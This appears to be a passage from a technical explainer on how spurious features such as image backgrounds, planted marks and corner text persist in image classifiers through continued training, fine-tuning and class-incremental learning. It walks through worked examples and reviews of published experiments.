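| Core margin c | Best spurious margin s | Background's share | Drop in score when the background is swapped | Probability of the correct class on exceptions |
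|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 100% | 4.39 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 39% | 2.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 18% | 2.22 | 98% |
| 15 | 1.10 | 7% | 2.20 | over 99.99% |

The share falls from 100% to 7%, although s only halves. Between c = 5 and c = 15, s hardly changes, and the share falls because the core margin triples. A falling share is therefore not evidence that the network has lost the background feature.

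Accuracy wouldn't reveal the remaining reliance either. In this idealised case, the network classifies every exception correctly once c exceeds about 1.42, but the background can still determine the classification when the bird is hard to see. For example, if c = 15 and the shape of a distant duck on grass provides only a twentieth of the usual evidence, the shape adds 0.75 to the waterbird score and the grass subtracts 1.10, so the network classifies the duck as a landbird.

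A real network may keep even more of the spurious feature than the table suggests, because the gradient that reduces s shrinks as the network becomes confident. If s is still 2.20 when c reaches 15, that gradient is about 170,000 times smaller than at c = 2. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes how, with the usual kinds of loss, gradient descent can take exponentially long to remove a spurious component once a model has learned it. Training for many more epochs at the same learning rate may therefore remove almost none of the spurious feature.

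The calculation does not fully explain the forgetting at λ = 0.6, where the best s also halves, from 0.41 to 0.20. It makes sense that a weak correlation leaves a small margin, but s describes only what reaches the output, so a small s doesn't explain why the decoded correlation falls.

### What the XOR proof establishes

The calculation assumes that the network finds the best s for each c. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead analyses the training process, for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh batches of examples. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which is the XOR function, and the third entry usually agrees with the label. The paper uses λ for the share of examples where the third entry disagrees with the label,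 so its λ = 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 here.

The network provably learns the spurious feature first, and the weights on that feature grow exponentially fast. The core weights can grow in the same way, but the spurious weights get a head start larger by a factor of roughly √d. The network soon classifies the examples whose spurious feature matches the label confidently, and those examples then do little to make it learn anything else.

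The main theorem covers extreme correlations, in which the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. After the network has trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious entry, its accuracy approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on exceptions. The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

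LaBonte and Muthukumar observed that networks retain the spurious feature, but did not prove it. They simulated small networks, most with 10 hidden units and inputs of 100 entries, and kept the share of exceptions fixed. When exceptions were common enough, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and around step 500 several units picked up the core feature while others kept the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues likewise concluded that the spurious feature is retained and that separate units carry the two features, but both studies considered similarly simple networks.

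They also prove a result for an idealised single unit. Its spurious margin settles at the log-odds (2.20 for λ = 0.9, as above), while its core weight grows until it overtakes the spurious weight. If the core weight starts at 0.01, their formula implies that this takes nearly five times as long at λ = 0.99 as at λ = 0.9. They ignore the effect of the growing core weight on the margins, which is reasonable until shortly before the two weights cross, but the question of retention only arises after that point.

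### When the prediction can fail

The halving rule depends on the exceptions continuing to push against the spurious feature. In a small dataset, the network can memorise them instead, as Sagawa and colleagues' network may have done with its 56 waterbirds on land. Suppose memorisation adds an extra margin m to the exceptions in the training set. For large c, the same calculation gives

s = ½ [log(λ / (1 − λ)) + m]

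With λ = 0.9 and m = 2, the best s is 2.10, almost as high as before the network learned the shape. A network can memorise more over more epochs, so extra training on a small dataset may hardly reduce its reliance on the background.

The rule also assumes that the core margin can grow freely and that only the two features affect the score. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies a linear task in which the core feature alone is enough for zero loss. It proves that ordinary training can still produce a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This happens because gradient descent tends towards the classifier that reaches a given margin on every example with the smallest weights. In that setting the shortcut's share would not fall to a few per cent.

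The choice of optimiser can also make a network keep less of a spurious feature. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can move almost as fast as those with large ones. This helps the network learn complex features, whose gradients are small at first. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Qiu and colleagues' experiment with Adam and SGD. Adam produced a higher decoded correlation for the core feature and a lower one for the spurious feature than SGD did. It also gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

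The learning rate also affects whether a spurious feature survives. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on similar strings with 10% exceptions, and on several image datasets. At large learning rates, units dominated by the spurious feature often did not stay that way, while core units did. They note that Qiu and colleagues, in contrast, found stable spurious units. They explain their result mainly by exceptions that the network gets wrong with high confidence. These errors produce strong gradients, and large steps probably make them more common by pushing s past its best value. More of the spurious feature is likely to remain if developers continue training at the small learning rate that many runs end with.

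The assumption that the subnetworks are separate is the hardest to check in a large image classifier. If the same units detect webbed feet and ripples, learning more about the feet could strengthen or damage the water feature in ways the formula doesn't account for.

For the bird classifier, an analyst can at least estimate λ by counting the exceptions in the training set. If 95% of backgrounds match, the log-odds are 2.94 and half of that is 1.47. The absolute values may not fit a real network, but their ratio gives a testable prediction about how much swapping the background changes the difference between the two logits. If the old checkpoint relied almost entirely on the background, further training on the same photographs should reduce this effect by at most about half. If the old checkpoint already recognised shape well, the effect should hardly change. A much larger drop would mean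 that one of the assumptions fails for this network. The analyst could then use a probe on balanced photographs to check whether the network still encodes water.

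## Checking what fine-tuning on new data leaves in place

When training continues on the same photographs, every waterbird on land pushes the classifier to rely less on the water feature. Fine-tuning on new photographs can make such exceptions more common or remove them. If the developers fine-tune the bird classifier on aviary photographs that show no water, relying on water neither helps the classifier nor causes errors. The classifier could do very well on these photographs and still respond to water as before. Network Dissection showed that about half of a network's units keep detecting the same concept during fine-tuning, but a unit can do this whether or not the predictions still rely on that unit.

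### Why an absent feature keeps its weight

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use the term "bias transfer" for a bias that a network learned in its first training and still shows after fine-tuning. They explain it with a linear classifier, in which each training image x with label y (1 or 0) changes the weights by the rule

w ← w − η (φ(w · x) − y) x

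where η is the learning rate and φ is the sigmoid function. Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of the image to the weights. The total change after any number of updates is a weighted sum of the new images. The set of all such sums is the span of the images, and the weights cannot change in any direction at right angles to it.

Suppose the bird classifier has three inputs: the shape *s* and background *b* from before, and a photographer's stamp *t*, which is 1 if the photograph has the stamp and 0 if not. In the old data the stamp appeared mostly on waterbirds, and the weights are (1, 2, 3). The first new photograph shows a waterbird on land without a stamp, so x = (1, −1, 0). Its score is 1 − 2 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. With η = 1, the weights change by 0.73 · (1, −1, 0) and become

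(1.73, 1.27, 3)

Training on more unstamped photographs can't change the stamp's weight, because the stamp's input is zero in all of them. If they show birds and backgrounds in every combination, training might bring the weights for shape, background and stamp to (4, 0, 3). The classifier now ignores the background, but a stamp still adds 3 to the score. A clearly visible landbird with a stamp scores −4 + 3 = −1, which is still correct. If the bird is half hidden, its shape contributes only −2, so the stamp raises the score to 1 and the classifier answers "waterbird".

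A feature that appears in the new data but never varies behaves differently. Leave out the stamp, give the classifier a constant term *c* that starts at 0, and fine-tune it on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds that are all on land. Now *b* is −1 in every photograph. Each update changes the background weight and the constant by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays at 2. Since land favours neither class any more, training brings *c* − w_b to zero, and both end up at 1. The classifier's sensitivity to the background has halved, although it never saw water, but it will go no lower however long training lasts. To remove it, the developers would need photographs with both backgrounds. (Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would also wear down an unused weight, usually slowly.)

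Deep networks follow this argument only roughly. A unit that stays inactive on all the new images gets almost no gradient. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses this to explain why fine-tuning on clean images fails to remove a backdoor, a response to a trigger pattern that an attacker has planted. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning left the sizes of units' weights mostly unchanged. But an inactive unit gets its input from earlier layers, so training on the new images can change what the unit detects by changing those layers. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical analysis of pretraining, points out that full fine-tuning can rotate the learned features, so the division between directions inside and outside the inherited features may change.

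Other theoretical work suggests that fine-tuning may keep a useless feature even where it could remove it. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which each input has its own path to the output. Fine-tuning such a network favours solutions that reuse inherited features, because a new feature carries a penalty that grows with its weight, while an inherited one carries no penalty as long as its weight keeps its sign. This helps if the first training picked out the right features, but the paper has to treat inherited false positives separately. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the same kind of network both reuse and refine its features.

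### Planted and natural cues

To test the idea on image classifiers, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and then adapted it to various smaller datasets without squares. They measured the share of correctly classified test images that the network misclassified once they added the square. A square can also cause errors by covering something important, so they compared the results with those of networks trained on ImageNet without squares.

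The square caused more errors in networks whose earlier training data included dog photographs with the square, and this held on several target datasets. The effect was clear when only the last layer was trained on the new data and weaker when all layers were. In CIFAR-10 tests with all layers trained, the square affected every other architecture less than ResNet-18, so the main results may overstate how well a small planted cue survives full fine-tuning. The number of dog photographs with a square had no clear effect on how much of the bias survived.

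Adding squares to the target data too, spread evenly over the classes, removed the bias when all layers could change, but did not fully remove it when only the last layer could.

The linear argument does not quite cover that second case. Salman and colleagues replaced the last layer with a new, randomly initialised one, so no old weight from the square to "dog" could have survived. Only the square's effect on the frozen features remained. For the new layer's output not to depend on the square, its weights must cancel this effect and still separate the classes, which may be impossible if the square activates features that the new task needs.

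The other experiments used more natural cues. In a subset of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. Salman and colleagues trained a network on these pictures, then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs without people. The presence of people still strongly affected its predictions, whether fine-tuning updated one layer or all of them. For CelebA, they trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using portraits of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other portraits, half old and half young within each gender, in three versions where men made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the portraits.

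In all three versions, the network was more sensitive to gender than one first trained on balanced data. The all-women version corresponds to the classifier shown only land. The appendix reports the greater sensitivity for every version and both ways of fine-tuning, although it and the main text differ on which mixed version one graph shows. But the direction of the sensitivity could change with the proportion of men, so the results don't show that the original association between men and old age always remained unchanged.

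Some biases persisted without being deliberately planted. ImageNet has the classes "tennis ball" and "chainlink fence", and networks trained on it respond to yellow circles and chain patterns. CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when Salman and colleagues laid these patterns over CIFAR-10 test images, the fine-tuned networks predicted particular classes far more often than others. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 predicted the classes almost evenly. The ImageNet classes were removed with the old output layer, so the fine-tuned networks must have kept the feature and connected it to a new class.

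| Cue and new data | Only the last layer updated | All layers updated |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, absent | bias remains | bias remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square, spread over all classes | not fully removed | removed |
| People, absent | bias remains | bias remains |
| Gender, women only, ages balanced | bias remains | bias remains |
| Gender, men and women, ages balanced | bias remains | bias remains |
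| Yellow circle or chain pattern, absent | bias remains | bias remains |

Developers can only balance the cues they know about. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can't see, such as JPEG compression settings. They recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The more closely the settings matched the classes, the better a linear probe could recover them from the network's features, and the more they interfered with recognising the object. The probes also became better at recovering other traces, such as the make of the camera. Stojnić and colleagues did not test how fine-tuning affects these traces. If all the new photographs come from one camera, its traces never vary, so fine-tuning would probably do little to remove the network's sensitivity to them.

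### When the new data correct the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and three comparison networks to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers on 1,024 portraits for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it.

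The network trained on gender ended up more biased than any of the comparison networks for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), but not for the other seven. Inherited bias was more likely to matter if the new data linked the attribute strongly to gender, or if the attribute was harder to learn than gender. It also faded with more data. Wang and Russakovsky tested this on the two extremes of the four, and the gender network matched the comparison network after about 512 portraits for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

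They also tried to correct the bias by changing the mix of the new data. In one experiment, a network first trained on unlabeled images had a false-positive gap of 0.46 between men and women when women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the gap to 0.27, with the same overall performance (an area under the curve of 0.88). At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the area under the curve fell slightly, to 0.85. Giving more weight to existing portraits instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less. Raising the women's share from 20% to 30% this way reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.34.

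The reductions don't show how much of the inherited bias went away, because the fine-tuning data also linked eyebags to men, and a less skewed mix reduces the bias from both sources together. Wang and Russakovsky also didn't probe the networks for gender, so the features may still encode it.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the people and the yellow circle still affected networks in which every layer had changed. The more important difference is that gender varied in all of Wang and Russakovsky's correction data, while the new data contained neither the people nor the circle. The results for the yellow square fit this account, because its effect survived full fine-tuning when the new images lacked the square, but not when the square appeared equally often in every class.

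The CelebA age experiment is harder to reconcile with these results. Gender varied in two of the three versions and had no correlation with age. All layers could change, and the 10,000 portraits were more than Wang and Russakovsky needed for eyebags. One possible reason is that the first network had learned the same task, so its age features were already mixed with gender. Age also looks different in men and women. Wang and Russakovsky left out the attribute "Young" for this reason, so their results may not apply to it.

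Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether models inherit social bias from CLIP. They used each of 29 versions of CLIP to train models that answer questions about images and write captions, then compared the biases before and after. Across 28 comparisons, no measure, task or attribute showed a consistently strong relationship between the two. They found that the versions became more alike during the new training, which adapted each of them to a frozen language model. This supports the view that new training can overwrite old differences, but the study doesn't track any single feature. Measured bias also depends on the choice of images. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photographs with guitars.

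### The learning rate and the path between checkpoints

In the linear classifier, a higher learning rate can't affect the stamp's weight, because the updates still add up to a weighted sum of unstamped photographs. In deep networks, the learning rate can determine whether the network keeps a cue, as Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*.

A network is called invariant to an attribute if giving the attribute random values doesn't raise the loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. For instance, two bird classifiers that both ignore backgrounds and rely on shapes are mechanistically similar, even if their weights differ. The definition doesn't measure degrees of reliance, so a classifier that has lost nine tenths of its reliance on water in the background still counts as relying on it.

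Lubana and colleagues connect this with the straight path between two sets of weights,

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above a straight line between the losses at its two ends. Otherwise there is a barrier. One conjecture is that a barrier means the networks are mechanistically different, provided it remains after reordering the units of one network to match the other's. This has been proved for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and experiments on larger networks support it.

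To test the conjecture, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that depended on the class. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on these images, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the original and fine-tuned networks stayed linearly connected and responded to the box in similar ways. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between them, and the fine-tuned network no longer responded to the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if every image in the first training had a box that matched its class. Such a network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to change to classify images without boxes.

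An analyst could run the same check on the bird classifier by averaging the weights of the old and new checkpoints and measuring the loss. A barrier would suggest that reliance has changed, but the absence of one shows little, because the converse of the conjecture doesn't hold. For the two-feature classifier, the usual loss is a convex function of the weights, so no straight path has a barrier. This includes the path from weights (1, 2) to (1, 0), even though that change ends all reliance on the background.

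Editing the images is a more direct test. In a second experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on only 2,500 images without boxes. The final column shows how often the network's answer matched the class indicated by the box after they replaced the picture around it with one from a random class. A network that ignored the box would score about 10%.

| Boxes in first training | Learning rate | Accuracy without box | Accuracy with matching box | Accuracy with random box | Answer follows box |
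|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of images | 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% of images | 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 90% of images | 0.001 | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% of images | 0.01 | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

The first network has a reasonable accuracy of 75.8% on images without boxes, but 17.5% on images with a box in a random place, so testing only on images without boxes would miss the problem. The higher learning rate made much more difference after training with 90% boxes than with 60%, perhaps because the first network had learned less about the objects with 90% boxes and fine-tuning had to change more.

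An even higher learning rate made the networks ignore the box, but their accuracy on images without boxes was often poor. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful features, which makes fine-tuning much like training from scratch. With only 2,500 images, training from scratch reached 47.5% accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues also linked large learning rates to less reliance on spurious features, though within a single training run. Methods designed to remove a cue try to do so without this loss of accuracy.

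### Which layers encode the shortcut

If fine-tuning can update only some layers, it matters where the network encodes the spurious feature and where it stops using the core one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied this by training two networks side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a spurious cue. The networks shared some layers, while the others were trained separately, so the networks could combine early layers trained on one kind of data with later layers trained on the other.

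On clean test images, a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights had an error of 2.1% after training on Waterbirds images with random backgrounds, and 18.2% after training on images whose backgrounds nearly always matched the bird. Almost none of this extra error appeared when the lower layers were trained on clean images and only the last layer on matched ones. The last layer can't learn the shortcut if the layers below don't make the background easy to use. When the lower layers were trained on matched images and the last layer on clean ones, the error was about 7.5%, which removed about two thirds of the extra error.

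Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the early layers encoding spurious features and the last layers forgetting core features. "Forgetting" can mislead here, because if a new last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, the layers below must still encode much of the bird's shape, and the old last layer had only stopped relying on it. The remaining third of the drop in accuracy comes from lower layers, where the core features had become harder to use.

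The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in all the main comparisons, but the location of the spurious feature varied. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of a watermark occurred in the first half of the transformer layers. For gender in CelebA, 59% occurred in the last quarter. Dataset and architecture together explained over 80% of this variation.

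These experiments concern shortcuts that a network learns during fine-tuning, and removing one it learned earlier may work differently. Still, they suggest that a team should not use a general rule to decide which layers to update. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements helped predict how much freezing particular layers or changing their learning rate would reduce the shortcut, but they did not help predict the effect of changing the weight decay.

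### Corner text on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, report what looks like an extreme case of persistence. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads, which set how much information flows from each patch of the image. In a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, head 10 in layer 8 concentrated on the corner of many chest X-rays, where hospitals print text such as patient identifiers. They called the head's behaviour on an image spurious if its average attention to the top-left corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre, which was the case for 123 of 200 images.

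At that point the transformer had been trained on ImageNet and not on any X-rays, so the head can't have learned that the text predicts disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that strong contrast in the corner predicted the head's behaviour. When they replaced the text with realistic surrounding texture, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 images and stayed about the same in the others. This is good evidence that the text attracts the head's attention.

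They then fine-tuned all 12 layers on X-rays for 15 epochs. Afterward, the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images, and it also did so in four others. In a separate run they updated only the last two layers, and 122 of the 123 images stayed above the threshold. That run doesn't test persistence, because attention in layer 8 depends only on the layers up to that point. Those layers were frozen, so the attention should not have changed at all.

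Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the result of full fine-tuning to the training data. The text on the X-rays is associated with particular hospitals, and disease rates differ between hospitals, so the loss function never penalises attention to the text and may even reward it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with X-rays whose text was unrelated to disease.

Another explanation is the low learning rate, which was 0.00002 at the top and fell by 15% with each layer towards the input, to about half that at layer 8 and less than a fifth at the first layer. The fine-tuning set also had only 200 images. Lubana and colleagues showed that a network trained at a low learning rate can keep a cue even when the new data contain no trace of it. The threshold also hides changes that don't cross it. The 123 images had an average ratio of 57.5 at first, so a typical image could lose most of its corner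 attention and still count as spurious. The average ratio over all 200 images did fall, from 35.6 to 29.2.

To test whether predictions rely on the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed it from a different transformer, which others had already fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. The predicted class changed for 4.9% of the images with spurious attention and 5.2% of the rest. In another X-ray classifier, it changed for even fewer images. Removing two more heads along with the first raised the first model's figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no significant difference between the groups.

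Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information about the text must be spread over many other heads, which make up for the loss. But the results would look the same if the classifier barely used the text. The two extra heads don't rule this out, because the researchers chose them for their narrow focus and did not show that they respond to text. With so few changed predictions, the test could also have missed a modest difference. Continued attention to the corner is therefore not evidence that the classifier still relies on the text. The researchers could have tested this by recording how the predicted probabilities, as well as the attention, changed on the X-rays from which they had already erased the text.

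A team could test why the attention persists by fine-tuning the same transformer at the original learning rate and at a higher one, each time on X-rays with their original text and on copies with the text shuffled between patients. If the attention survives shuffling at the original rate but not at the higher one, the learning rate explains the persistence better than the text's correlation with disease does. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose erasing the text from the training images instead. That would keep the transformer from learning a link between text and disease, but the head attended to corners before it saw any X-rays, and fine-tuning on images without text would probably do little to change that.

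## Checking for attribution drift when new classes are added

The bird classifier's developers may want to add penguins one year and gulls the next, while still having it recognise the ducks it learned first. In class-incremental training, new classes arrive in batches called tasks. After each task, the network has to choose among all the classes so far, without being told which task a photograph belongs to.

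Training on the new classes alone quickly destroys accuracy on the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of photographs from earlier tasks that developers mix into later training. A buffer of 1,000 photographs is common in experiments. When the last 20 of 200 bird species are added, a buffer that size holds only five or six photographs of each of the 180 old species.

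With so few examples, the classifier can come to rely on the background instead of the object. Suppose all six stored ducks are on lakes and the new penguins stand on ice. Water now distinguishes ducks from penguins just as reliably as the bill does, and training on penguins may also alter the features that detected the duck's bill. If the two-feature classifier's weights for shape and background go from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2, a duck on a lake still scores 3, while a duck on grass would drop from +1 to −1. The test ducks are all on lakes too, so accuracy stays the same even though the water's share of the attribution rises from a third to two thirds.

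### Evidence from changing the cue

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) report in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* that this can happen in real networks. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks. In a biased task, half the classes appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in grey. To measure the network's reliance on colour, they switched only the colour of test images it had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

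If the first task was biased, the network made more of these errors on the tenth task, even though the nine tasks after the first were unbiased. A biased tenth task also raised the errors on the first. Accuracy was about the same with and without the bias, so it would not have revealed the difference. Training methods that protected old knowledge more strongly carried more of the old bias forward, and those that allowed the network to change more let new bias spread to old classes.

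This experiment was easier than class-incremental training because the network knew which task each test image came from. Lee and colleagues also ran a class-incremental version with watermarks, which ImageNet networks associate with cartons. Bias again carried forward, but they saw no effect on older classes, possibly because the network assigned so many images to the newest classes anyway. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) describes a related problem in which a network trained on tasks in sequence relies on a misleading cue, even though a network trained on all the tasks together can learn the true rule.

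### The pointing test on birds

In *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network's heatmaps stay on the object as new classes are added. They used CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species in which people have outlined the birds. A ResNet-18 first learned 100 species from 3,000 photographs, then learned ten more in each of ten further tasks, from five photographs per species. The buffer kept four photographs of each original species and one of each later one.

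They made Grad-CAM heatmaps and checked whether the highest point lay on the bird or the background. Among correctly classified photographs, it was on the bird in 80.0% of cases right after the network had learned the species, and in 68.9% after the last task.

This evidence for hidden drift is weaker than it looks because accuracy fell from 67.8% on the first 100 species to 19.8% on all 200, so the correctly classified photographs at the end were probably a much smaller and different set. Some of the figures also conflict. For TOPIC, another training method in the same test, the heatmap peaked on the bird in 72.7% of photographs, and 97.4% of those predictions were correct, which implies an accuracy of about 70% or more averaged over tasks. Yet the paper lists TOPIC's final accuracy as 26.2%. Perhaps the pointing test used an easier form of classification.

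### Stored heatmaps as targets

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by storing heatmaps along with the photographs:

1. After each task, choose some of its photographs for the buffer.
2. Compute a heatmap for each with the current network and store it. For a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM needs only 7 by 7 values.
3. While training on later tasks, recompute the heatmaps of the stored photographs.
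4. Add the average difference between the new and stored heatmaps to the loss:

L = L_task + average of Σ_i |S_i − Ŝ_i|

Here S_i is the current score at position i, and Ŝ_i is the stored one.

Final accuracy on the birds rose from 19.8% to 23.6%, with similar gains on other datasets. But by the measure above, the stored heatmaps did not slow the drift. The share of correct predictions with a peak on the bird fell from 82.1% to 70.3%, a drop of 11.8 points compared with 11.1 for plain replay. Among all predictions, the drop was slightly smaller with stored heatmaps than with plain replay (15.6 points compared with 17.4).

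Using stored heatmaps as targets can also preserve the network's mistakes. Suppose the network already gives 60% of the relevance to water and 40% to the duck when the developers store a duck's heatmap. If later training moves the network to 20% water and 80% duck, the penalty is |0.2 − 0.6| + |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.8. If the network keeps the original split, the penalty is zero. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) calls this a self-referential drift loop.

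The target for a single photograph stays at 60%, so the penalty preserves the error but doesn't increase it, and "loop" is slightly too strong a word for this. The error can still grow across tasks, because the targets for each new class come from a network that may have drifted further.

At least one earlier method of this kind, TASS, avoids the flaw, although Elisha and colleagues say that such methods share it. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2022) describe TASS in *Task-Adaptive Saliency Guidance for Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning*. It takes its targets from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in an image, and it penalises relevance along the object's boundary to keep relevance from spilling into the background. It needs no stored photographs.

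### Concepts as targets

C3L, a method from Elisha and colleagues, uses parts of the object as targets. Before the classifier is trained on a task, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) lists visual attributes for each class, such as "curved beak". SAM 3, a model that finds image regions matching a phrase, then marks these attributes in the photographs. An optional filter drops concepts that SAM 3 finds in fewer than 15% of a class's images, such as "graceful posture", which has no clear location. The marked regions form the concept mask, and everything else counts as background. Neither model uses the classifier's heatmaps, so drift in those heatmaps can't affect the mask.

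The loss has two extra terms:

L = L_task + λ_concept · L_concept + λ_stab · L_stab

For each stored photograph, C3L computes a relevance map by layer-wise relevance propagation and rescales it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Apart from a constant factor, the concept term is

L_concept = −Σ log S_i, over the pixels i in the concept mask

It is zero when every concept pixel has the highest relevance in the image. Background pixels do not enter into it.

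The stability term compares the background part of the map, B, with the background part stored when the photograph entered the buffer, B_ref:

L_stab = 1 − (B · B_ref) / (‖B‖ ‖B_ref‖)

This term is one minus the cosine similarity, so it depends on the pattern of background relevance but not its strength. It stays at zero if the lake's relevance halves, but rises to one if that relevance moves from the lake to the grass. The stored background map comes from the classifier, so if the network already relied on the lake, the term tends to keep the lake as the main background cue. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that C3L weakens such old cues without fully removing them.

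### Why concept relevance can crowd out the background

The concept term doesn't mention the background, but Elisha and colleagues expect it to reduce background relevance anyway. Because relevance propagation approximately conserves the total, the concept and background relevance add up to the class's logit:

background relevance ≈ logit × (1 − concept share)

If the logit stays at 10, raising the concept's share of the relevance from 50% to 80% lowers the background relevance from 5 to 2. They call this the crowding-out effect and treat it as a hypothesis, since the logit can also change.

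An invented photograph with two concept patches and three background patches shows how the effect can fail. All three outcomes below bring the concept term to zero:

| | Concept patches | Background patches | Logit | Concept term | Background share | Background relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3 | 5, 0, 0 | 10 | 1.43 | 50% | 5 |
| Relevance moves to concepts | 4, 4 | 2, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 20% | 2 |
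| Logit grows | 10, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 25 | 0 | 20% | 5 |
| Relevance evens out | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

When the logit grows, the background's share falls although its contribution is unchanged. If the relevance evens out instead, even the background's share stays the same, because the term only requires the concept patches to be as bright as the brightest patch. The stability term would discourage the second outcome, since relevance has spread to a new background patch, but it doesn't prevent the logit from growing.

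Elisha and colleagues tracked relevance in a vision transformer as it learned the bird species in ten tasks of 20. For test photographs from the first task, the values were:

| After task | Concept share of logit | Background share of logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The shares moved as predicted. However, Elisha and colleagues don't report the logits, and if the average logit grew by 64%, the background would contribute as much at the end as at the start. Positive and negative relevance can also cancel within these totals. They also give no figures for a network trained with plain replay, so we can't tell how much of the shift C3L caused.

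### Accuracy and the source of the gains

C3L clearly improves accuracy. The results below are from the ten-task bird test with a ResNet-18 and a buffer of 1,000 photographs. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 64.3% | 14.3 |
| TASS | 70.2% | 10.4 |
| Stored Grad-CAM maps | 72.2% | 9.1 |
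| Stored relevance-propagation maps | 73.3% | 8.4 |
| C3L | 79.7% | 5.3 |
| Training on all classes at once | 83.0% | |

C3L also had the highest accuracy of the continual-learning methods on four other datasets and with a vision transformer. With the transformer, C3L reached 83.7% on the birds, compared with 79.2% for the best competing method. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, C3L reached 82.7% with the full buffer and 80.4% with a buffer of only 200 images.

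Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from:

| Vision transformer | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| C3L | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| Without the stability term | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Without the concept term | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Without either | 70.9% | 72.3% |

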